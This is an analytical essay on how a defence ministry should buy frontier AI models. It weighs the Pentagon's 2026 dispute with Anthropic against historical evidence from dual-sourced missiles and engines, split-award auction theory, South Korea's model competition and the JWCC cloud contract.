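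At the appeals court hearing in May, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. All frontier models are unpredictable, so by this reasoning any supplier's risk of being designated would depend mostly on whether officials trust it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the decision for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Some companies may respond by avoiding military work, and others by not disclosing their doubts about a model. Either response would hurt a buyer that wants several good suppliers and honest warnings from them.

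### Two reasons for buying several models

Michael has given two reasons for using several models, and they don't require the same policy. One is that he does not want a single company to be able to set military policy by attaching conditions to its product. He told CNBC that the department had learned its one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

Michael's other reason would apply even if the Pentagon and Anthropic had never quarrelled. He said in September that relying on one model was a mistake because the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week. If the Pentagon had relied only on Gemini, for example, and Google had fallen behind, soldiers would have been stuck with an inferior tool.

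Excluding Anthropic serves the first purpose but undermines the second. A department that wants whichever model is best this month should keep every strong developer available, including a difficult one. If four developers each have the best model a quarter of the time, a buyer that bars one of them has to use the second-best model a quarter of the time. How much this matters depends on the gap between the best and second-best models, which may be negligible for summarising documents and large for finding flaws in software.

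### How alternatives weaken a supplier's limits

Competition makes suppliers better at whatever the buyer rewards, such as low prices. If the buyer makes permission for every lawful use a condition of entry, as Hegseth did in January 2026, suppliers must compete to be permissive or lose the business. A supplier can use its leverage to impose limits on use, as well as other terms, and a second source reduces that leverage whether the terms are good or bad.

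Suppose the ministry's supplier prohibits a use that the ministry values at $1 billion over 200 days. Without a replacement, the ministry would lose $2 billion by giving up the system, so it accepts the prohibition. With a replacement ready that is 80% as good, giving up the first system costs only $400 million. If the second supplier permits the use, the ministry gains $600 million by switching. If the second supplier has the same prohibition, the ministry gains nothing by switching, and the limit survives. A replacement that makes it cheaper to shut down a misaligned system therefore also makes it cheaper to drop a supplier over its ethical limits, unless the second supplier has the same limits.

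OpenAI's actions in February partly fit this account. On the morning of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with Anthropic. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) observed that this could complicate the Pentagon's search for a replacement. By that night OpenAI had its own agreement with the department. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the demand for full flexibility, then hastily added guardrails on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. Customers and employees can therefore reward limits that a government buyer does not want. It is unclear how much these guardrails restrict. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he had a reason to be critical because OpenAI had just taken his customer.

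Competition explains only part of what happened to Anthropic. An ordinary buyer with other vendors would have let the contract lapse, and Anthropic would have lost up to $200 million. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company, a threat only a government can make. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the cancellations could reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The government also made its threats when no other model was ready on the classified networks, so it did not need a working second source to reject the limits. Competition and coercion both worked against Anthropic's limits, and we can't tell from a single dispute how much each contributed. A better test would be a government that uses several models and doesn't want to punish anyone. If suppliers' limits still disappeared there, the objection would be much stronger.

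### Who should set the limits

The government replies that Anthropic never had the right to set these limits. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Amodei. A company with admirable conditions today may have a new owner and worse conditions in five years. On this view, the purpose of buying from several suppliers is to let the buyer escape any one supplier's limits, and a buyer cannot deny suppliers leverage only when it disagrees with them.

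The America First Policy Institute supports the government's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on its behalf that commanders face uncertainty if the vendor of a critical system reserves control over some lawful uses of it. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission in an emergency. Amodei answers that the two restrictions covered broad areas of use and had nothing to do with operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

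A buyer can plan around a supplier's fixed limits. A department with five suppliers could use Claude for intelligence summaries and give any work that Anthropic prohibits to another supplier. It would therefore have less need for all of them to accept identical terms, an advantage Hegseth gave up with his rule. The drawback is that staff would have to know which model they may use for which job, which is harder when one platform combines many tasks.

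Anthropic also defended its limits as technical advice. It thought Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed guardrails came from knowledge of how the models fail. Engineers set load limits on bridges for similar reasons, and people don't see this as an attempt to control the roads. The comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly because the law had not kept pace with AI. AI can combine scattered data about millions of people in ways that legislators never considered, so permission for "all lawful uses" may include uses that no elected body has ever decided on.

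This is a serious weakness in the government's reply. Congress enacted neither the "any lawful use" rule, which Hegseth imposed by memorandum, nor Anthropic's restrictions, which were clauses in a usage policy. Setting military policy through contracts has other drawbacks, since a clause binds one supplier, lasts only as long as the contract, and may be hidden from the public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relied on records of the four developers' military work that the news outlet The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

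A law that prohibited certain military uses of AI would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape it by changing vendors, and no company could lose business to a competitor for respecting it. It would also satisfy the demand that elected authorities set the rules. Until such a law exists, using several suppliers to limit corporate power will probably also weaken the limits companies place on military use.

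## Whether a second source pays: the evidence from weapons buying

A second supplier gives a buyer an alternative in a dispute with the first, but adding one costs money. Weapons buyers have usually hoped that competition would lower prices enough to cover that cost. The US armed forces have used second suppliers for missiles, torpedoes and jet engines since the 1960s, with results ranging from large savings to large losses.

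### The break-even test

Before a second company can produce an existing missile, it needs the drawings, tools and test equipment, and it has to build missiles that pass the military's tests. Splitting the order also makes production more expensive. Factories become more efficient with practice, and two factories that share an order each get less of it. On an 85% learning curve, which is common for missiles, each doubling of a factory's total output reduces the cost of the next missile to 85% of what it was. If two factories make 2,000 missiles each instead of one factory making 4,000, each stops one doubling earlier, and its last missile costs about 18% more than the single factory's last missile would have.

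However, managers work harder to reduce costs when they can lose business. Birkler and Large, in *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, describe companies that put their best people on competitive programmes and bought new equipment with their own money. At one factory they visited in 1986, a programme without competition had 30 support engineers, while a comparable one with competition had three.

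Both men worked for RAND, a US research organisation that has a method for weighing these effects in advance. The method in RAND's *Determining When Competition Is a Reasonable Strategy for the Production Phase* (2009) is to calculate the required cost reduction, which is how far prices must fall for the buyer to break even. Suppose a single supplier would charge $10 billion for an order. Qualifying a second source costs $500 million, and the lost learning and economies of scale add $300 million. Prices must then fall by 8%:

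*Required cost reduction = (start-up cost + lost learning and scale) / single-source price = ($0.5 billion + $0.3 billion) / $10 billion = 8%*

The buyer can compare this figure with the price cuts that earlier competitions achieved. Delay increases the cut needed to break even. If the first supplier has already delivered $4 billion of the order when the second is ready, the buyer must recover the $800 million from the remaining $6 billion, so prices must fall by 13%. The start-up costs also come years before the savings, so a buyer who values money now more than money later needs an even larger cut.

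The $10 billion is the least certain number in the formula, because once a buyer brings in a second source, nobody can observe what the first would have charged as the only supplier.

### The Tomahawk missile

The Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile launched from ships and submarines. At first General Dynamics built the airframe and McDonnell Douglas the guidance system. The early missiles performed poorly, and neither company was responsible for the whole product. In 1982 the programme office got each company to teach the other its half of the work. Each could then build complete missiles and compete for the larger share of each year's order.

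Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis (2011), in *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs*, count dual-sourcing the missile as a clear success and recommend using the approach much more widely. They report that the missile's reliability rose from 80% to 97%, while its price fell from about $2.75 million to $0.6 million.

Competition may not explain all of either improvement. The same agreement required each company to guarantee the whole missile it built, which General Dynamics had refused to do while McDonnell Douglas made the guidance system. Clear responsibility might have raised reliability even without a rival. The price had already halved before the first competitive purchase in 1985, from $2.54 million to $1.24 million in 1985 dollars, according to Birkler and Large. It more than halved again by 1989. Part of the early fall probably came from the companies' growing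 experience in building the missile, though they also knew that competition was coming.

Estimates of the total savings range from $433 million, by General Dynamics, to $1.5 billion, based on the programme office's data. Much of the disagreement is about what a single supplier would have charged. The programme office assumed that a single supplier's costs would have followed an 87.1% learning curve, which it fitted to the first two years of prices. Including two more years of prices would have changed the curve to 86.1% and reduced the estimated savings by about $500 million.

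The value of a Navy estimate of $630 million depends on which year's dollars it is in. According to Birkler and Large, it is in the dollars of each year concerned, not adjusted for inflation, and comes to $270 million in 1989 dollars after discounting for the delay. Gansler and colleagues treat it as 1982 dollars and convert it to $1.4 billion in 2010 dollars, which is too high if Birkler and Large are right.

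The savings also came later than planned. The programme office expected to break even after 500 to 600 missiles, but it took about 1,400. In 1986, the second year of competition, the Navy was still about $70 million short of breaking even.

General Dynamics argued that the Navy could have had low prices without paying for two producers. In 1985 it had bid for all of the next few years' production, and it calculated that accepting would have saved the Navy $189 million. The programme office did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that General Dynamics had made the offer while facing a rival, and that nobody could count on further price cuts once the rival had gone. The office could point to the company's bid for 1988, which was well below what the company had projected it would charge as the only supplier.

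Birkler and Large conclude that competition saved a substantial amount, but under favourable conditions. Setting up the second producer cost less than 2% of the projected production cost, and the Navy planned to buy more than 4,000 missiles. General Dynamics had also projected cost reductions so slow that a rival could easily beat them. Boeing, the only producer of a similar air-launched missile, cut its unit cost by a larger percentage. Its 1,600th missile cost 15% as much as its first, compared with 23% for the Tomahawk. But Boeing had won its contract in a competition, and the Tomahawk was a more complex missile.

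### Two engines for one fighter

The best-known success involved two different designs. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine powered the F-15 fighter, and the Air Force planned to use it in the new F-16 too. The engine could stall when pilots changed the throttle rapidly, and the Air Force lost several F-15s this way. A stall would be more dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine. The Air Force and Pratt & Whitney could not agree on who should pay for the repairs.

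General Electric had meanwhile developed a rival design with its own money, which became the F110. In 1984 the Air Force gave General Electric 75% of the first year's order and Pratt & Whitney 25%. The companies competed for shares every year until 1994. By then Pratt & Whitney was selling an improved F100. Gansler and colleagues reproduce these figures:

| Measure | Original F100 | General Electric F110 | Improved F100 |
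|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |
| Stalls per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the first four years of competition cut the total cost of buying, running and maintaining the engines by 21%.

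Gansler and colleagues defend the Air Force's decision to bear the expense of supporting two engines, against critics who have asked why it didn't give General Electric the whole order. They argue that Pratt & Whitney had years to fix the F100 as the only supplier and did so only once it had a rival. If General Electric had received the whole order, it would have had the same weak incentives that Pratt & Whitney had before.

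Still, some of the improvement may have come with time, because later engines tend to be better than earlier ones. This also makes the prices hard to compare. In *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012) point out that the improved F100 had so many new parts that Pratt & Whitney had to repeat much of its learning. They adjusted for this and also studied a competition to build the F404, an engine for the Navy's F/A-18. Across the two cases, they estimated savings of 11 to 18% of the purchase price.

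Those percentages leave out the cost of setting up the second source, which was large for the F404 engine. The Navy gave General Electric's design to Pratt & Whitney so that both could build the engine, then ended the competition after four years. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023) reports that the Navy had paid Pratt & Whitney $300 million for 215 engines, and that most of the money had gone into production facilities. A competition can therefore lower prices and still waste money if the buyer ends it too soon.

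### The second engine the Pentagon cancelled

The F-35 fighter looked like an ideal case for a second engine supplier, because the US and its partners planned to buy more than 3,000 aircraft. Pratt & Whitney was developing one engine, the F135, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing another, the F136, to fit the same aircraft.

Woolsey and colleagues calculated that the second engine would add $8.8 billion in costs, in 2006 dollars. About $2.1 billion was mainly for finishing its development, a similar sum was mostly for higher purchase costs, and the remaining $4.6 billion was for operating and supporting two kinds of engine until 2065. To recover this through competition on the price of new engines alone, that price would have to fall by 40%, which they considered implausible. If the companies also competed on spare parts, repairs and other support, an 18% saving on the combined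 cost would be enough. Earlier engine competitions had saved 11–18% on purchase prices, but the researchers found no past cases from which to estimate savings on support.

Gansler and colleagues compare this with two other official analyses. GAO put the required saving at 10.3%, and the Pentagon's cost analysis group put it at 25.6%. The estimates differed mainly because GAO assumed that competition would push the companies to pay for improving the engines after they entered service, while the other two studies assumed the government would pay. If the F-35 repeated the 21% saving that GAO had estimated for the F-16's engines, a second engine would pay for itself in two of the three analyses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics* counted GAO's analysis as favouring a second engine and the other two as opposing it.

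All three analyses also found benefits that they did not express in dollars. For example, a fault in one engine would ground only part of the fleet, and General Electric would keep making fighter engines. These are the benefits that matter most to a buyer who fears dependence, but a test based on prices leaves them out.

The Pentagon tried for several years to cancel the F136, but Congress kept restoring the money. In 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, Congress ordered the department to keep funding two engines. Congress relented in 2011. The official reason was that the savings would not make up for the high initial cost. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* adds that many officials thought pressure on the next few budgets had mattered more than the long-term benefits.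 This is plausible because most of the development cost fell within five years, while the savings would have been spread over decades. General Electric and Rolls-Royce offered to continue with their own money, but gave up in December 2011.

### What the studies found

Gansler and colleagues list 13 studies from 1964 to 1979, with savings of 12% to 52%. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Congress that competition saved 25% or more, and officials repeated this figure for two decades. The list describes all the savings as "net", meaning that the cost of the second source has already been subtracted. This is doubtful for at least some of them. The 1974 study that found an average saving of 37%, for example, left out the cost of holding the competitions.

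By the 1980s researchers were less confident that a second source saved money. GAO's *Cost Effectiveness of Dual Sourcing for Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984) could not reach a conclusion because it lacked analyses comparing costs with benefits. It found that the military had mostly set up second sources to preserve industrial capacity for a war, with lower prices a secondary aim. In *Second Sourcing* (1989), Riordan and Sappington built a theoretical model of defence buying in which a second source often left society worse off than a single source. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a thesis at Virginia Tech, examined four missile programmes and found that dual sourcing had lost money on all of them.

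Boger, Greer and Liao (1989), in *Competition in Defense Acquisition*, offer an explanation for the mixture of gains and losses. They took seven programmes with data they could verify and compared the results with how busy the aerospace industry was at the time:

| Programme | Years with two sources | Share of industry capacity in use | Saving or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOW missile | 1971–1975 | 63.5% | 26.0% saving |
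| Rockeye bomb | 1972–1973 | 70.9% | 25.5% saving |
| Bullpup missile | 1961–1964 | 76.2% | 18.7% saving |
| Sparrow missile | 1977–1980 | 81.6% | 25.0% loss |
| Sidewinder missile | 1963–1971 | 82.3% | 71.3% loss |
| Shillelagh missile | 1968–1969 | 87.0% | 4.7% loss |
| MK-46 torpedo | 1966–1969 | 91.6% | 30.9% loss |

The three programmes that saved money ran when factories had capacity to spare, and the four that lost money ran when factories were busy. A company with idle workers will accept a thin profit to win an order, but one with plenty of other work can bid high and not mind losing. Seven cases are too few to establish a precise rule, and the heaviest loss did not occur in the busiest period. But the pattern makes economic sense, and it suggests that having two suppliers doesn't guarantee they will compete on price.

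All these percentages depend on an estimate of what a single source would have charged. Letts and colleagues cite RAND's work on the Shillelagh missile, where different methods produced results from a 79% saving to a 14% loss. Because the choice of method can change the result this much, an average across studies means little.

### Correcting for how buyers choose

The studies also suffer from selection bias, because buyers don't add second sources at random. If they add them mainly for troublesome missiles, dual-sourced missiles will look expensive even if competition has lowered their price. But officials who add a second source only where they forecast savings will tend to find them, and their results will be too optimistic a guide to other programmes.

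Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, studied how the Pentagon chose which tactical missiles to dual-source and what happened to their cost. The Pentagon added second sources more often after quality problems and when the two companies would have found it hard to collude, but suppliers' failure to reduce costs did not drive the choice. These tendencies could bias a simple cost comparison in opposite directions, because a defective missile is probably expensive to fix, while companies that can't collude have to compete. After correcting for how the Pentagon chose the missiles, Lyon found that dual-sourcing reduced costs significantly.

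Earlier work by the same economist suggests that the gains depend on how complex the weapon is. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000) followed 14 missile systems for an average of 12.5 years each and classified them by the complexity of their guidance and control. A second source brought no apparent savings for simple missiles. For complex ones, the companies learned faster but lost economies of scale, and the average missile became cheaper by the seventh year. Lyon left open whether the savings covered the cost of transferring the technology.

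These two studies are the best reason to believe that rivalry itself lowers prices, because the 2006 study addresses selection directly and the 2000 study shows a plausible mechanism. They cover only missiles, though, and a buyer who gives up before the seventh year may never see the benefit. The evidence for better quality is more consistent than the evidence for savings. In both the Tomahawk and the F-16 engine programmes, the military brought in a rival because the product was unreliable, and it became much more reliable.

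### What carries over to AI

Lost learning is a large factor in the missile calculations but matters much less for AI. A trained model costs little to copy, so a developer does not need a long production run to become efficient. Rival frontier developers have already trained their models for other customers, whereas the government would have had to finish paying for the F136. AI developers also do not have to teach each other how to build their products, a transfer that can fail badly. Letts and colleagues describe an Army ammunition contract in which the second source had the original maker's technical data, but its subcontractor still produced fuses that did not work, and the Army lost $20 million. If lost learning and lost scale are set to zero in the $10 billion example, the required price cut falls from 8% to 5%.

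Integration and testing matter more. Two AI models are different designs, as the two engines were, so the engines are a better guide than the Tomahawk. About half of the F136's extra cost came from operating and supporting two kinds of engine. The US Navy bought its Littoral Combat Ship in two designs from two contractors, and Gansler and colleagues attribute part of its higher running costs to training crews for both. Officials who use two AI models likewise need to learn how each one behaves and where it is weak.

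Developers also replace their models far more often than the military replaces an engine. If connecting and testing a second supplier's model costs $50 million, repeating this for ten successive versions will cost the ministry $500 million. Letts and colleagues note that buyers are especially reluctant to add a second source when a product will soon be obsolete, because they will have to pay for qualification again. The researchers recommend open architectures, in which standard connections let a buyer replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Such designs would reduce the largest remaining cost of a second AI supplier.

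How far prices will fall is harder to predict. There are few close precedents, since the Institute for Defense Analyses found only a handful of formal competitions in about 25 years between different weapons that were near substitutes. Lyon's results for complex missiles are encouraging, because he expected rivalry to help most where a contract cannot specify everything the buyer wants, and a contract for an AI model can't list every question it should answer well. The findings of Boger and colleagues are less encouraging, because an AI company without enough computing power to serve all its customers is like a missile factory in wartime and has little reason to offer a government a discount.

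A second source that fails the price test may still be worth having as insurance. Suppose the ministry will spend the $10 billion on AI over ten years, and that a second supplier costs $500 million to qualify but lowers prices by only 2%, or $200 million. The ministry is then $300 million worse off. But in the earlier example, having a replacement ready reduced the loss from a sudden withdrawal by $1.6 billion, from $2 billion to $400 million. Paying $300 million for that protection is reasonable if the ministry thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that its first supplier will withdraw without warning during those ten years, or about 2% a year.

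## Dividing the work so that suppliers keep competing

A buyer that pays for a second supplier has to give it enough work to keep it interested, without guaranteeing either supplier so much that it stops competing. The buyer chooses how many suppliers to use, what share of the work to guarantee each one, how much to leave open to competition, and how often to hold a new round of bidding. *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* (2012), which used game theory to model weapons purchases split between two suppliers, found that some combinations of rounds, order sizes and shares give companies a reason to bid higher.

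### How much work to guarantee

The office that bought the Tomahawk cruise missile guaranteed each of its two producers 30% of the annual order and let them compete on price for the other 40%. A company that lost could keep its factory running and bid again the next year. But it could also charge a high price for its guaranteed 30%, even if it won none of the other 40%.

Suppose that either of two suppliers can do a ministry's work for $100 million a year, that a smaller share costs proportionally less, and that the ministry will pay at most $135 million for all of it. The lower bidder gets 70% of the work and the other gets 30%, each at the rate it bid. A supplier that bids the maximum and loses still makes a profit of $10.5 million. To make as much by winning, it must bid at least $115 million, so neither supplier has a reason to go lower. In a winner-take-all contest, they would undercut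 each other until the price was close to $100 million.

If *c* is the cost of the whole job, *m* the most the buyer will pay, and *g* the share guaranteed to each supplier, then:

*Lowest worthwhile bid = c + (m − c) × g / (1 − g)*

| Guaranteed to each supplier | Open to competition | Lowest worthwhile bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $100 million |
| 10% | 80% | $104 million |
| 20% | 60% | $109 million |
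| 30% | 40% | $115 million |
| 40% | 20% | $123 million |
| 50% | 0% | $135 million |

The formula covers a single round, and companies that compete every year may behave differently. The Tomahawk competition officially began in 1985, but Birkler and Large thought it became serious only in 1987, when McDonnell Douglas bid about 15% less than General Dynamics and won 60% of the order. General Dynamics had barely cut its price until then. It was able to cut its price sharply the next year because it was still producing missiles. The guarantee may have contributed to the slow start, but each company was also still learning to build the other's half of the missile.

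A buyer can keep the guarantee and still get lower bids if it reduces the maximum price, for example by inviting more companies to bid than will receive work. In *Dual Sourcing with Price Discovery*, Alcalde and Dahm (2016) propose a procedure that divides the work between the two best bidders in shares that depend on their bids, and uses the losing bids to set the maximum price. If the losing bids are competitive enough, the buyer can spend less than in a standard auction for a single supplier. In the ministry's case, a third company's offer of $107 million would replace the $135 million maximum, and the lowest worthwhile bid with a 30% guarantee would fall from $115 million to $103 million.

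### Bidding to lose

The ministry could also use the bids to decide whether to split the work. In a split-award auction, each of two suppliers quotes one price for the whole job and another for half of it. The buyer takes the cheapest of three options: the first supplier's whole bid, the second supplier's whole bid, or the sum of the two half bids. Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, analysed this auction for suppliers that know each other's costs. They found that the bids have strong features of collusion, although each supplier pursues only its own profit.

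Suppose the whole job costs either supplier $100 million and half of it costs $45 million. Half the job might be this cheap if, for example, a developer is short of computing power and would have to turn away other customers to do all of it. If the ministry accepted only whole bids, competition would push the price down to about $100 million. Now suppose that both suppliers bid $110 million for the whole job and $55 million for half. All three options cost $110 million. The ministry, which prefers to have two suppliers, splits the work, and each supplier earns $10 million. Neither can do better by changing its bid alone:

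| One supplier's change | What the ministry buys | That supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Half from each | $10 million |
| Bids $109 million for the whole | The whole job from this supplier | $9 million |
| Bids $54 million for half | Half from each | $9 million |
| Bids $56 million for half | The whole job from either, chosen at random | $5 million on average |

This is called "bidding to lose". A supplier quotes a price for the whole job that it expects to be too high to win, which steers the buyer towards splitting the work. The split lowers production costs by $10 million, but the ministry pays $10 million more than it would in a winner-take-all auction. The suppliers together therefore make $20 million more profit.

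With these costs, the suppliers can charge at most $110 million this way, because above that price each would earn more by undercutting the other for all the work. For example, if both bid $120 million for the whole and $60 million for half, each earns $15 million from the split, but one that bids just under $120 million for the whole earns almost $20 million. The suppliers could also settle on a lower price, though they would earn less.

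The overcharge arises only if splitting the job makes it cheaper to produce. If half the job costs $50 million, undercutting is profitable at any price above $100 million, so the overcharge disappears. If half costs $60 million, two suppliers would need at least $120 million, and one supplier will win everything for about $100 million. AI work may often fit the second case, because connecting, testing and clearing a model costs about the same however much work it does. A ministry that wants two suppliers for continuity therefore can't rely on the auction to produce them, and has to guarantee the second one a share and accept the cost.

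Bidding to lose is also harder when there is a third supplier. If two companies split the work for a total of $110 million, a third with the same costs earns nothing, so it has an incentive to offer the whole job for $105 million or half of it for $50 million.

Suppliers also find it harder to coordinate on bidding to lose when they do not know each other's costs. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in split award auctions*, point out that either supplier can veto a split by asking a very high price for its half, because the buyer adds the two half prices together. The suppliers therefore have to set compatible prices without knowing what price the other needs. In the model, they still coordinate by quoting a split price that stays the same whether their own costs are high or low.

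### When a split still benefits the buyer

A buyer rarely knows in advance whether one supplier or two will be cheaper. *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) models an auction in which either could be cheaper and each supplier knows only its own costs. In the model, suppliers with low costs bid aggressively for the whole job, while those with high costs aim for half. The buyer splits the work only when doing so lowers the cost of production.

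When an auction allows the work to be split, the buyer pays less than in a winner-take-all auction if it splits the work and more if one supplier gets everything. Suppose that allowing a split saves the ministry $15 million when it splits the work and costs it $5 million when it does not. The ministry then gains on average if it splits the work more than a quarter of the time. The suppliers can gain too, because they and the ministry share the savings from cheaper production. An official who sees high bids for the whole job should therefore count the savings from splits before concluding that the auction is failing.

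Even so, the auction in this model gives all the work to one supplier more often than is efficient, which is a drawback for a buyer worried about dependence. The researchers also examined bids from a US defence programme and found patterns consistent with bidding to lose, but one programme can't show how common such bidding is.

### Paying more now to keep a rival capable

A buyer that takes the lowest bid every year may find after a few years that nobody else can do the work. Suppose the ministry could buy everything from its cheaper supplier for $100 million a year. Giving 30% of the work to a rival that charges 10% more would add $3 million a year. If the rival would otherwise leave after three years, and the remaining supplier would then raise its price by 10%, splitting the work would avoid an increase of $10 million a year from the fourth year onwards. The total avoided would exceed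 the total extra cost during the fifth year.

*Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* examines this trade-off in a two-round model where suppliers learn from production and have to pay to enter. Splitting the work sometimes reduced the total expected cost. The case for splitting was often stronger when the buyer could not commit to a long contract, which is a common problem for governments with annual budgets.

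Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, tested the idea with a model based on real launches and prices. Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed to launch US government satellites until 2006, when they combined their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). SpaceX later ended ULA's monopoly. In the model, companies gain know-how from each launch, which makes their rockets cheaper and more reliable, but this know-how fades over time. The researchers compared a government that chooses the best offer for the current launch with one that also considers how its choice will affect the suppliers' future abilities.

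Two competing companies tend to put too little effort into winning launches for the experience they bring. A government that looks ahead can make up for this and benefit later. But when ULA was the only seller, the government did better by committing to judge each launch separately, because ULA then had to cut its prices to persuade the government to launch at all. Earlier theoretical work cited in the study found that such a commitment can be best even with two suppliers, since it makes them compete harder. A supplier that expects the buyer to keep it in business has less reason to offer a low price.

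The study also contains evidence both for and against having more suppliers. In the model, the 2006 merger benefited the government because the two rocket families could share what their makers had learned. SpaceX's entry also benefited the government, and it doubled the probability that ULA would want to develop a cheaper rocket. These results come from simulations, and the researchers had to take some important costs from industry sources instead of estimating them.

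SpaceX gained much of its experience by launching its own Starlink satellites. Frontier AI developers likewise improve their models by serving commercial customers, so a ministry does not have to pay for their general abilities. But they can learn how the ministry's classified networks, data and staff work only from the ministry itself. A guarantee of 10% might be enough to maintain that knowledge, though nobody has measured how much work an AI supplier needs to stay ready. In the earlier table, that guarantee raises the lowest worthwhile bid by only about 4%.

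AI work is also easier to divide than missile production. Software can send one request in ten to the second model and change the proportion overnight. If it chooses those requests at random, the ministry can run the kind of blind comparison the Pentagon lacked when it replaced Claude.

The ministry could then adjust the competed share every few months based on prices and test results, under contracts it has already signed. Holding a new purchasing competition each time would be slow, and a different model may be in the lead by the time the ministry awards the order. Orders under the Pentagon's main cloud contract take an average of 45 business days to award, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

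### Starting with many suppliers and eliminating some

South Korea's government has used elimination to make AI developers compete. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build national foundation models with public support. It planned to review them about every six months until two remained. In the first review, in January 2026, it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, and then opened a place for a new team. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud for reusing a trained component from a Chinese model, so it was judging independence as well as performance.

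A team that may lose everything at the next review has a stronger motive to improve than one with a guaranteed 30% share. The government also pays for several teams only while it is still finding out which are good. But a government that wants to keep two suppliers can't credibly threaten to eliminate either of the last two. To keep up the pressure, it would need to tie their shares to performance or leave room for an outsider to enter. Reopening a place was one way to do that.

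### One cloud supplier or four

The Pentagon signed up several cloud suppliers but guaranteed them almost nothing. In 2018 it had planned to give one company its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. That company would have hosted about 80% of the department's existing applications.

Most of the companies that advised the Pentagon on buying cloud services recommended contracts with several suppliers. Officials planned to use only one, and GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a ruling on Oracle's challenge to that plan, records their reasons. Connecting different companies' clouds takes complicated manual work, and each mistake can give attackers a way in. A department official also testified that the Pentagon had too few technical experts to bring in several vendors at once. GAO found these reasons sound enough to reject the challenge,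 and they apply to AI as well.

Microsoft won the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud contract in 2019, and Amazon sued. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* explained that the department's needs had changed, that it understood cloud computing better and that its users wanted several clouds. In December 2022 the department signed the successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

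JWCC had a ceiling of $9 billion, but Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars* reports that it guaranteed each company only $100,000. The first orders treated the four equally, at up to $3.8 million each, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*. Later orders did not. Sweetspot's *JWCC*, a page from a company that tracks government contracts, gives these totals for mid-2026:

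| Company | Money committed | Share of money | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $390.2 million | 52% | 77 |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 32% | 79 |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 13% | 20 |
| Google | $21.6 million | 3% | 14 |

Another tracker's data, in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026), put the total at $1 billion but the shares were similar, with 55% for AWS and 28% for Microsoft. Economists summarise such shares as an effective number of suppliers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the figures in the table it is about 2.5, so the work is as concentrated as if two and a half equal companies were doing it, though still less concentrated than JEDI would have been.

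### How a panel becomes a single supplier

Many Pentagon offices depend more on one supplier than the totals suggest. In November 2024 the Army placed a cloud order with AWS worth up to $886 million. HigherGov's *HC105023D0005-W519TC25FA004*, a database record of the order, shows only one bid, although it lists the order as subject to the rule that gives all four companies a fair opportunity. The order's description specifies AWS services. An April 2026 order from the Missile Defense Agency, worth up to $398 million, also went to AWS after a single bid, according to HigherGov. By comparison, HigherGov valued all of Google's JWCC orders up to December 2025 at no more than $84 million.

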